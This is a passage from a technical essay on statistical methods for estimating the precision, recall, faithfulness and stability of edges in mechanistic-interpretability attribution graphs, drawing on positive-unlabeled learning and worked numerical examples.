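A better estimate is possible if we assume that the marked positives are a random sample of all positives, an assumption Elkan and Noto (2008) formalised in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. For edges, this means that every real edge had the same chance of being recorded. The confirmed edges should then be spread over the ranking in the same way as the unrecorded real edges. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) is based on this idea.

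The share of confirmed edges above the cut-off therefore estimates recall. Here it is 34/62, or 55%. The base rate times the number of all edges gives the number of real edges in the graph, and multiplying that by recall gives the number of real edges above the cut-off. Dividing by the number of retained edges gives precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate}\times\text{recall}\times\text{all edges}}{\text{retained edges}} = \frac{0.31\times0.548\times2{,}000}{400} = 0.85$$

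Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use the same formula. It gives the right answer here because the example supplies the true base rate of 31%. A researcher with only the 62 confirmed edges would have to get the base rate from somewhere else, and any error in it carries over in full:

| Assumed base rate | Estimated precision of the top 400 |
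|---|---|
| 20% | 55% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 31% | 85% |
| 40% | 110% |

A precision of 110% is impossible, and Jain and colleagues treat out-of-range results like this as a sign that an assumption may have failed. A failed assumption can also produce a plausible estimate, such as 25%, in which case the result gives no sign of the problem.

The recall estimate is also noisy. Even if the researcher knew the base rate was exactly 31%, the 95% lower limit on precision would be only about 68%.

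The base rate and the total in the formula have to refer to the same set of edges. The image-stream graphs that Mazur and colleagues built had on average 1.8 million raw edges, 274,000 after merging token positions and 21,000 after pruning. Combining a base rate measured on the pruned edges with the total of 274,000 from before pruning would make the estimated precision 13 times too high.

### What the record can do without a base rate

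Recall doesn't depend on the base rate, so the confirmed edges are enough to estimate the share of real edges a cut-off loses. They can also be used to compare two rankings of the same edges. Ranking B, introduced earlier, would have about 30 of the 62 confirmed edges in its top 400, compared with 34 for ranking A. A's estimated precision is therefore 34/30, or about 1.13, times B's, whatever the base rate is.

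Bekker and Davis describe a measure for choosing between classifiers that also needs no base rate: recall squared divided by the share of items retained. It is high when precision and recall are both high. In the example graph it is 0.5 for the top 100 edges, 1.5 for the top 400 and 1.8 for the top 800, so a researcher using it to set the cut-off would keep 800 edges, with a precision of 65%. Because the measure balances precision against recall, it doesn't help a researcher reach a 90% precision target.

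### Why the base rate is out of reach

An edge missing from the record may be false, or it may be true but unrecorded, and the record doesn't show which. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* that the base rate is not identifiable without further assumptions, meaning that different base rates can produce exactly the same data.

The example graph illustrates the proof. In the original version, 620 edges are real and each had a 10% chance of being recorded. In a second version, half of those edges, picked evenly across the ranking, are false, and each of the 310 real ones had a 20% chance of being recorded. The researcher still expects 62 confirmed edges, with 34 in the top 400, but the base rate is now 15.5% and the precision of the top 400 is 42.5%. More confirmed edges wouldn't tell the two versions apart.

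To get further, the researcher has to assume something about the false edges. The weakest assumption Bekker and Davis list is irreducibility, meaning that the false edges can't include a group distributed exactly like the real ones. This rules out the second version of the graph. A stronger and more practical assumption is that some identifiable group of edges is entirely real. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) studies alternatives to irreducibility, but a researcher would still have to justify whichever assumption they chose.

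### An upper limit from the top of the ranking

The record does put a ceiling on the base rate, because no group of edges can have a precision above 100%. Setting precision to at most 1 in the formula gives

$$\text{base rate} \le \frac{\text{retained edges}/\text{all edges}}{\text{recall}}$$

for every cut-off. The top 100 are 5% of all edges and contain 15.8% of the real ones, so the base rate can be at most 0.05/0.158, or about 32%. The ceiling is so close to the true 31% because 98 of those 100 edges are real.

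In practice the researcher has to estimate the 15.8% from the record, which would have about ten confirmed edges in the top 100. If chance put seven there, the ceiling would be 44%. With 13, it would be 24%, which is below the true base rate. About one record in three would have seven or fewer, or 13 or more.

Using the ceiling as an estimate of the base rate assumes that the top group is all real, but the precision of highly ranked edges is what the researcher wanted to find out. In ranking B, only 78% of the top 100 are real. The ceiling is then about 40%, and using it as the base rate this time gives a plausible precision of 96% for the top 400, when the true figure is 75%.

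Garg and colleagues choose the group automatically by finding the cut-off that minimizes the ratio in the formula plus a penalty for having few confirmed items above the cut-off. A smaller group tends to be purer but gives a noisier ratio, so the penalty balances bias against random error. With 62 confirmed edges, the random error dominates. On the example graph's average counts, at a 95% confidence level, the method would choose the top 800 edges and estimate a base rate of 48%.

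### Elkan and Noto's estimator, and later ones

Elkan and Noto go through the recording rate $c$, the chance that a real edge is on the record. If that chance is the same for every real edge, then among edges with score $x$

$$\Pr(\text{real}\mid x) = \frac{\Pr(\text{on record}\mid x)}{c}$$

because an edge gets onto the record only if it is real and someone also recorded it. Of the edges ranked 201–400 in the example graph, 7.5% are on the record, and dividing by a recording rate of 10% gives the correct share of real edges, 75%. The same division turns the naive 8.5% for the top 400 into 85%.

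One can estimate $c$ by training a classifier to predict which items are on the record, then averaging its predictions over the recorded items. In a simulated example with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, this method gave an estimate of 0.193 from only 20 labelled points, close to the true value of 0.2.

Elkan and Noto's estimator works well only if positives and negatives hardly overlap. It is derived by assuming that any item like a recorded one is certainly positive, but many edges with the same score as a confirmed edge are false. Applied to the five score bands of the example graph, it gives a recording rate of 6.2% instead of 10%, a base rate of 50% and a precision of 138%. Elkan and Noto also mention using the largest prediction instead of the average. This gives a recording rate of 9.8% here and is the same calculation as the ceiling from the top 100. They advise against it because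 it varies more, but it works better than the average when real and false edges overlap.

Later estimators mostly try to allow for overlap. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a remedy for the upward bias that amounts to ruling out any base rate that would imply more real items in some score range than the total number of items there. Lin (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, reduces each item to a single score, then applies methods from multiple testing for estimating how many hypotheses are true. Edges already have a single score, so they need no reduction, but the unidentifiable part of the problem remains.

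Jain and colleagues tested how much these errors matter on 12 datasets, usually with 1,000 labelled examples. Their corrections generally recovered a classifier's performance well when given the true base rate. Estimated rates often worked well too, but a bad estimate can make the corrected result less accurate than the uncorrected one. On a set of bank records, treating unlabelled items as negative produced an error of 0.04 in the area under the curve. Correcting with the true base rate reduced the error to 0.007, while correcting with estimated rates increased it to about 0.1.

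### When some confirmed edges are false

A lenient check lets false edges onto the record. Jain and colleagues cover this case as well. Let $\alpha$ be the base rate, $\beta$ the share of recorded edges that are real, $g$ the share of recorded edges above the cut-off and $r$ the share of all edges above it. If the false edges on the record are a random sample of all false edges, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,g-(1-\beta)\,r}{\beta-\alpha}$$

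Suppose 12 of the 62 recorded edges are false. Few false edges rank in the top 400, so on average about 28 of the 62 would rank there instead of 34, and the uncorrected precision estimate would be 70%. Setting $\beta$ to 50/62 in the formula raises the recall estimate from 45% to 55% and the precision estimate to 85%.

The researcher now needs to know two shares instead of one. The assumption about the false edges is also doubtful, because if a researcher mostly tests strong edges, most of the false edges they record will have high scores. If all 12 false edges were in the top 400, the top 400 would contain about 39 recorded edges. The uncorrected estimate would be 97%, and the correction would raise it to 123%.

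### Records that favour high scores

The random-sample assumption is the weakest part of this approach for edges, because researchers tend to test strong, readable edges first. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that labelled examples are often the more obvious positives.

The next table shows how the estimates for the top 400 change when real edges near the top are more likely to be recorded. Each record has 62 edges, and the figures are averages over many records. The fourth column uses the true base rate, and the last column assumes the top 100 are all real.

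| How real edges get onto the record | In the top 400 | Estimated recall | Precision, true base rate | Precision, top 100 assumed real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 34 | 55% | 85% | 87% |
| Top 400 1.2 times as likely | 37 | 59% | 92% | 87% |
| Top 400 three times as likely | 49 | 78% | 122% | 87% |
| Top 100 three times as likely | 41 | 66% | 102% | 46% |

With the true base rate, a preference of only 20% for the top 400 lifts the estimate above a 90% target. The last column differs because it compares the density of confirmed edges in the top 400 with the density in the top 100. A preference that applies equally to both cancels out, but a preference for the very top makes the rest look worse than it is. The direction of the error so depends on where the base rate came from.

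If the researcher knew each real edge's chance of being recorded, called its propensity score, the reweighting described earlier would correct the bias. In the bottom row of the table, this chance is about 23% for real edges in the top 100 and 7.6% for the others. Reweighting the 41 confirmed edges recovers the total of 340 real edges, which gives a precision of 85% without a base rate.

But these chances are rarely known, and estimating them brings back the earlier ambiguity. If 7.5% of the edges in a score band are on record, then 75% may be real, each with a 10% chance of being recorded, or 30% may be real, each with a 25% chance. Bekker and colleagues explain that telling these cases apart requires something more, for instance an assumption that whether an edge was recorded depends on fewer traits than whether it is real. If recording depended only on whether the features were readable,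 the researcher could split the edges by readability and treat the confirmed edges in each group as a random sample of that group's real edges. Each group would still need its own base-rate estimate, from perhaps 50 confirmed edges in one and 12 in the other. If recording depended on the score itself, as in the table, splitting by readability would not help.

Fitted models can also degenerate. *PUe* (2026) warns that some give propensity scores near 1 to labelled items and near 0 to the rest. Each confirmed edge then counts only once, and the precision estimate drops back to 8.5%. The earlier limit on reweighting also applies, so *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) has to assume that practically every positive had some chance of being labelled.

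Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a test of whether a record is random:

1. Use the base rate to work out how many positives are missing from the record. For the example graph this is 558.
2. Fill the gap with the unrecorded items that a classifier finds most similar to the recorded ones.
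3. Draw many random records from this completed set.
4. Check whether the actual record differs from the completed set more than the random ones do.

The first step limits the test's use here, because the missing base rate was the original problem. Teisseyre and colleagues also point out that modelling becomes impossible if labelling depended on something outside the data, such as a researcher's hunch.

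### Adding edges that are certainly false

A researcher who has no refuted edges could try scoring decoys, which are edges that can't be real, and counting how many reach the cut-off. Suppose 2,000 decoys had the same spread of scores as the false edges in the example graph. About 87 would score high enough to enter the top 400. Even if every edge in the graph were false, one would expect only about 87 false edges in the top 400, so precision there should be at least 78%. This lower limit can be calculated without knowing the base rate.

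However, this estimate is reliable only if the decoys resemble the false edges. The decoys most certain to be false are impossible edges, such as one from a later layer to an earlier one. Influence cannot travel along such an edge, so its direct-effect score is zero by construction. None of these decoys would reach a cut-off, so the estimated precision would be 100% for any graph.

Shuffled edges can serve as decoys for estimating how many high-scoring edges are false, but they can lead a researcher to overestimate precision. To make them, the researcher could scramble the entries of a target's encoder vector, so that it reads a meaningless direction, and compute the edge score as usual. This shows what scores arise by chance, but false edges often have high scores for other reasons, such as a transcoder that misrepresents the network. Suppose 60 of the top 400 edges are false, 40 of them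 because of such transcoder errors. If the decoys imitated only the other 20, the researcher would estimate a precision of 95%, when the true precision is 85%.

Decoys also interfere with the pruning algorithm described earlier, which divides each edge weight by the total input to its target. Adding decoys before that step changes the scores of the genuine edges, while decoys added afterwards haven't gone through the same calculation. *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the PC Algorithm* (Strobl, Spirtes and Visweswaran, 2016) describes a related difficulty with causal graphs, where shuffling the data works only for the parts of the algorithm that split into a separate search for each node's causes. The paper instead derives a p-value for each edge from many statistical tests. This isn't possible for a direct-effect score because it has no sampling noise.

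Knock-offs are a more refined kind of decoy. Yu, Kaufmann and Lederer (2021), in *False Discovery Rates in Biological Networks*, use them for networks of genes or brain regions, where an edge means that two variables remain correlated after accounting for all the others:

1. For each pair, measure the size $T$ of this remaining correlation.
2. Draw a fake value from the distribution that chance would produce for an unconnected pair, and call its size $T^\circ$.
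3. Let $W$ be the larger of the two, with a plus sign if the genuine value is larger and a minus sign if the fake one is.
4. Choose the smallest threshold $t$ at which the number of pairs with $W \le -t$ is at most, say, 10% of the number with $W \ge t$.

For an unconnected pair, either value is equally likely to be larger. The number of pairs below $-t$ is therefore a rough estimate of the number of false edges above $t$. With 18 pairs below $-t$ and 200 above $t$, the estimated share of false edges is 9%.

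This controls the false share only on average, and a researcher with one graph needs a stronger guarantee. The theorem also counts an edge as false only if its two variables are uncorrelated. Variables linked only through a third one are correlated too, so the proof doesn't guarantee control of the false share for direct edges, which the method is meant to find. The method did control it in simulations of networks with these indirect links.

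That gap would be much wider in attribution graphs, because a false edge with a high score would beat its knock-off almost every time and count as real. The same problem occurs in genetics. *BIGKnock* uses knock-offs to reduce false findings from correlated genetic variants, but notes that they can't help when several genes share the same regulatory element. A knock-off can rule out chance as the explanation for a high score, but an intervention check also catches errors not caused by chance.

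### Thirty random checks

A researcher who checks 30 new edges drawn at random from the top 400, and records every failure, doesn't need most of these methods. The pass rate estimates precision directly, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The 62 confirmed edges give a standard error of about 9 points, even if they are a perfectly random sample and the researcher knows the base rate exactly.

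Spending the 30 checks on the base rate instead would be a mistake. A random sample of 30 edges from the whole graph would estimate the base rate with a standard error of 8 points, and using that estimate in the formula would add an error of about 23 points to the estimated precision of the top 400.

Claesen and colleagues found that adding known negatives improved their estimates only slightly, but they had supplied the base rate. Negatives matter far more without it. Suppose the 62 confirmed edges came from 200 random checks of the whole graph, and the researcher discarded the 138 failures. About 40 of the 200 checked edges would have been in the top 400, and 34 of those would have passed and six failed. If the researcher had kept those six failures, they could have calculated the top 400's 85% precision by dividing 34 by 40.

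## Does the precision hold for new prompts and for the circuit as a whole?

A precision guarantee covers the edges the researcher randomly sampled from. If they sampled from the top 200 edges of one graph, the guarantee applies to those 200 edges on that prompt, with that transcoder and that intervention check. The same cut-off may give a different precision in another graph. Even if nearly all 200 edges are real, together they may reproduce only a small part of what the model does.

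### New prompts and new tasks

An edge can have a strong effect on one prompt and a weak effect on another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 Small on many prompts for the same task. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. If an edge's effects were normally distributed with that spread, and it needed at least half its average effect to pass, it would fail on about 16% of prompts.

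The nodes also change from prompt to prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and measured what share of each circuit's units appear in at least half of the circuits. The median share was 89% for attention heads and MLPs but 4% for single neurons. For sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, the share averaged 17% and was 5% or less on three of the six tasks. Most edges validated on one prompt may therefore be absent from the next prompt's graph.

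Checking only the edges that recur doesn't solve this. Li and Subramani tested a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. When they removed the 256 features that most prompts shared, accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

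A better remedy is to make the prompts part of the random sample:

1. Define the kind of prompt the claim is about and draw 29 of them at random.
2. Build a graph for each one, using the same pruning rule and cut-off.
3. Draw one retained edge at random from each graph and check it.

If all 29 edges pass, the average precision of such graphs is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for 29 independent edges from one graph. The researcher can also take several edges from each graph, but edges from the same graph may pass or fail together, so the researcher has to treat each graph as a cluster.

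The average precision can be high even when some graphs have low precision. If four out of five graphs have a precision of 98% and the fifth has 60%, the average is just over 90%. To make a claim about individual graphs, the researcher could check every retained edge in 29 random graphs. If all 29 meet the target, then at least 90% of the graphs for such prompts meet it, again with 95% confidence. Checking every retained edge is realistic only when one run checks many edges.

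The sample also has to include the different forms a task can take. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether the circuit for one variant stayed faithful on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the faithfulness of a circuit for recalling the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth. These results make it risky to assume that precision carries over between variants, although they measure faithfulness rather than precision.

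### Other transcoders and rescaled scores

A new transcoder has different features, so the old checks tested edges that the new graph doesn't contain. The old validated set can still suggest a cut-off, which the researcher then tests with new checks, such as 26 passes in a row for 200 retained edges. The same applies to a new model. In the earlier comparison of two robot models, attribution scores predicted measured effects almost perfectly in one and hardly at all in the other.

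Li and Subramani found that features recurred across prompts about as often on three tasks when the autoencoder's dictionary was four times as large. This doesn't show that edges between the larger dictionary's features would pass a check equally often.

A less obvious problem is that when scores depend on the rest of the graph, the same cut-off can keep very different numbers of edges in different graphs. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the edges that account for 95% of the effect on the output. This rule keeps ten edges in a graph where ten edges carry 95% of the influence, but 950 in a graph where the influence is spread equally over 1,000 edges.

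A fixed numerical cut-off on normalised weights has a similar problem. An edge with a weight of 0.6 supplies 60% of its target's input if the other inputs add up to 0.4, but only 10% if they add up to 5.4. Switching off the source lowers the target's input by the same amount in both cases, yet a cut-off that keeps the edge in the first graph could drop it from the second. The researcher can run new checks on each graph or calibrate the whole pruning rule on a random sample of graphs, as in the three steps above.

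### Edges dropped after the cut-off

Some retained edges may not lie on any path from the prompt to the output. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn that ranking edges independently can produce such disconnected sets. They tested this with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the top-ranked edges recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

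Removing disconnected edges therefore makes sense, but the guarantee was made for the set that included them. Suppose 180 of 200 retained edges are real, so precision is 90%. If 40 edges are disconnected and 38 of them are real, removing them leaves 142 real edges out of 160, or about 89%. Precision could also rise if false edges are more likely than real ones to be disconnected.

The remedy is to apply the cut-off and remove the disconnected edges before drawing the sample. This also works with several candidate cut-offs, because the pruning depends only on the scores, so the researcher can work out every candidate graph before checking any edges. If removing a refuted edge later disconnects other edges, the researcher should leave those in the graph.

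### When 90% overall hides 60% in the middle

Because precision is an average, false edges can be concentrated in one part of the network. Here is an invented graph that exactly meets a 90% target:

| Layers | Retained edges | Would survive a check | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90 | 88 | 98% |
| Middle | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Late | 70 | 68 | 97% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

This matters because explanations usually follow a chain of edges through the network. If edges fail independently, a reader who assumes 90% precision everywhere would expect a three-edge chain to be entirely real 73% of the time. For a chain with one edge from each layer range, the true figure is 57%.

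A random sample of 26 edges would include only about five from the middle layers. To show that every range of layers meets the target, the researcher has to sample each range separately and get 23, 18 and 21 passes in a row, for a total of 62 checks. Each range's test can use the full 5% error probability as long as the researcher claims only that all three ranges meet the target. If one range misses the target, the researcher will make that claim only if that range passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

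### How much circuits change

Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts for each task 100 times and extracted a new circuit each time. On average, two of these circuits shared 56% of their combined edges. With paraphrased prompts the average was 80%, which they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable under resampling. Changing how the method estimated or averaged the scores could reduce the overlap even more. In one Llama model, some choices produced circuits that overlapped with a typical circuit by less than 10%, but those circuits had at most 33 edges, so a few differences had a large effect.

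Measured overlap also depends on how ties in the ranking are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten top-ranked attention heads in a normal model with those in a model where most weights were zero. The two sets overlapped a lot when the software broke ties in a fixed order, but much less when it broke them at random, so some of the apparent agreement came from the order in which the software listed the heads.

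Circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, with some prompts using tokens that were rare in the training data and others using common ones. Two circuits from the same model shared on average between 37% and 80% of their combined edges, depending on the model. The edges found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges almost as much as on that range. Only 1% to 2% of these edges reappeared in every repeat extraction. An edge's presence in one published circuit may therefore be partly due to chance, even if the circuit as a whole works.

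### Why a stable edge may still fail

CIRCUS, Parekh's method, keeps the edges that survive every pruning setting. If each stricter setting only removes edges from the previous one, CIRCUS keeps the same edges as the strictest setting alone. The nine mixed settings described earlier avoid this, and Parekh found that the edges surviving all nine differed from those kept by any one setting on 42 of 50 prompts.

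The nodes that CIRCUS kept had a causal effect. When Parekh copied their activations from a prompt with a different answer, the output moved 57% as far towards that answer as it did with the nodes from all settings combined. With the same number of random nodes, the figure was 20%. This experiment tested the nodes as a group, so it doesn't show how many of the edges would pass a check.

*Certified Circuits* varies the data instead:

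1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, and run any circuit-discovery method on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the method selects each edge.
3. Keep the edges whose selection rate is above a threshold $\tau$, after allowing for sampling error.

Suppose someone then changes $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$ the random deletion removes all of them, and the changed dataset leaves the same examples as the original. An edge's selection rate can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. For it to stay above one half, $\tau-(1-p^r)$ has to be at least 0.5, which gives

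$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With a deletion probability of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95, the default for the image models, the guarantee covers only one added, removed or replaced example ($r = 1$). Larger datasets allow more deletion, and the largest $r$ reported is 59. On three language tasks in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than the ordinary ones and still reached 100% accuracy.

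Both methods test whether an edge returns when the researcher repeats the analysis, so they can't detect an error that recurs every time. Every pruning setting can produce the same mistake, and *Certified Circuits* would certify a false edge if the discovery method selected it on every dataset. In CIRCUS, stability also partly reflects the original ranking. Edges that survived all 25 settings had, on average, about 70 times the influence of those that survived only one. This helps explain why stability was only weakly correlated with the effect of removing an edge.

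A set of stable edges is still a good candidate for calibration, because the researcher can choose the set before running any checks. One of Parekh's sets had 625 edges, and checking 28 of them at random without a failure would show that the set's precision is at least 90%.

### Precise graphs that explain little

Faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that the retained edges reproduce together, can differ greatly from precision in either direction.

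A graph can be precise but unfaithful. Suppose we keep the top 200 edges of the example graph, 190 of which are real, and the model prefers the right answer by 10 units. Suppose also that the effects of edges add up, with the 190 real edges we kept contributing 4 units and the 430 real edges we dropped contributing the other 6, or about 0.014 each. Precision is then 95%, but faithfulness is only 40%. The AtP\* diagnostic for missed effects could correctly rule out any dropped edge with an effect above 0.05, and this gap would remain.

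An invented example shows the reverse. A circuit has 20 edges, and the check measures whether removing an edge changes the model's output. Two edges have no backup, so removing either one changes the output. The other 18 form nine pairs, and either edge in a pair can carry the pair's information alone. Removing just one edge of a pair therefore leaves the output unchanged, so all 18 fail the check.

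| Graph | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak edges dropped | 95% | 31% | 40% |
| Redundant pairs | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The recall in the second row is correct only if no other edge in the model would pass. The 18 redundant edges carry information, and removing both edges of a pair would show this. But 20 edges form 190 pairs and 200 edges form 19,900, so testing pairs quickly becomes impractical.

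Real circuits can resemble the second graph. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) removed edges one at a time from circuits that preserved a model's accuracy on a task. In the median circuit, no single removal lowered accuracy by five percentage points or more. Edges with smaller effects could still pass a less demanding check, so precision wasn't necessarily zero. The paper also retrained models so that the same tasks needed far fewer edges. In circuits with eight edges or fewer, every edge was typically necessary.

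Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found more direct evidence of redundancy. They searched GPT-2 for two circuits for the name task, penalising the second for reusing edges from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, but each reached 100% accuracy with every other edge set to zero. Removing either circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance, even with nearly all of the other's edges still in place, so the two circuits aren't simply backups for each other. The results also show that a circuit can be highly faithful without being the only one that can do the task.

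### Which measure supports which claim?

Precision is the relevant measure for a claim about a single mechanism, such as a Texas feature exciting a "say Austin" feature, because faithfulness can be high even if that edge does nothing. A faithful circuit can also include separate mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box, they got one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the first task and 0.70 on the second. Circuits found for either task alone mostly failed on the other.

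Precise edges may account for little of the model's behaviour, so a claim that the graph explains how the model completes a prompt also requires faithfulness. But the way a circuit is tested can inflate its faithfulness score. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all outgoing connections of every source in the circuit, instead of only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

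A circuit can have a better faithfulness score and still be the worse circuit, even when the score is calculated correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size from four discovery methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since the score compares whole output distributions and the test compares only the chosen answers. But replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate the replacement values. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the incorrect ranking reversed in 96.

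The completeness and replacement scores often reported with attribution graphs are not substitutes for a faithfulness test, because both are calculated from the edge weights and any errors in those weights affect the scores. Birardi and Paulo define replacement as the share of influence from prompt to output that flows through the chosen features, and completeness as the share of the graph's inputs that come from those features. For the prompt about Dallas, their automatic grouping scored 0.53 on replacement and 0.83 on completeness, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 for a human-annotated graph.

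Stability matters because a researcher who repeats the analysis with different prompts or thresholds should get much the same graph. If stability is low, they may not. Stability is also easy to measure because it doesn't require intervention checks.

### Reporting the measures together

Estimating recall also requires checking some edges below the cut-off. In the example graph, a cut-off at 200 edges drops 1,800. If the researcher checks 40 of these at random and 10 pass, about 450 of the dropped edges are real. With about 190 real edges above the cut-off, recall is roughly 30%. The 90% confidence interval for the share of dropped edges that are real is 14% to 39%, which puts recall between about 21% and 43%.

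An invented report on the top 200 edges could look like this:

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At least 90%, with 95% confidence | 26 random retained edges, all confirmed |
| Recall | About 30% (21% to 43%) | 40 random dropped edges, 10 confirmed |
| Faithfulness | 40% on this prompt | Only the 200 edges left intact, all others replaced with values from another prompt |
| Stability | 130 of the 200 edges | Edges that survive all nine pruning settings |

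Faithfulness and recall are both low here, which suggests that the graph leaves out many weak but real edges. Keeping the top 800 edges would raise recall to 84% and probably improve faithfulness, but precision would fall to 65%. A researcher can publish two graphs, one with the top 200 edges for claims about single mechanisms and one with the top 800 for claims about the behaviour as a whole, and report precision, recall and faithfulness for each.
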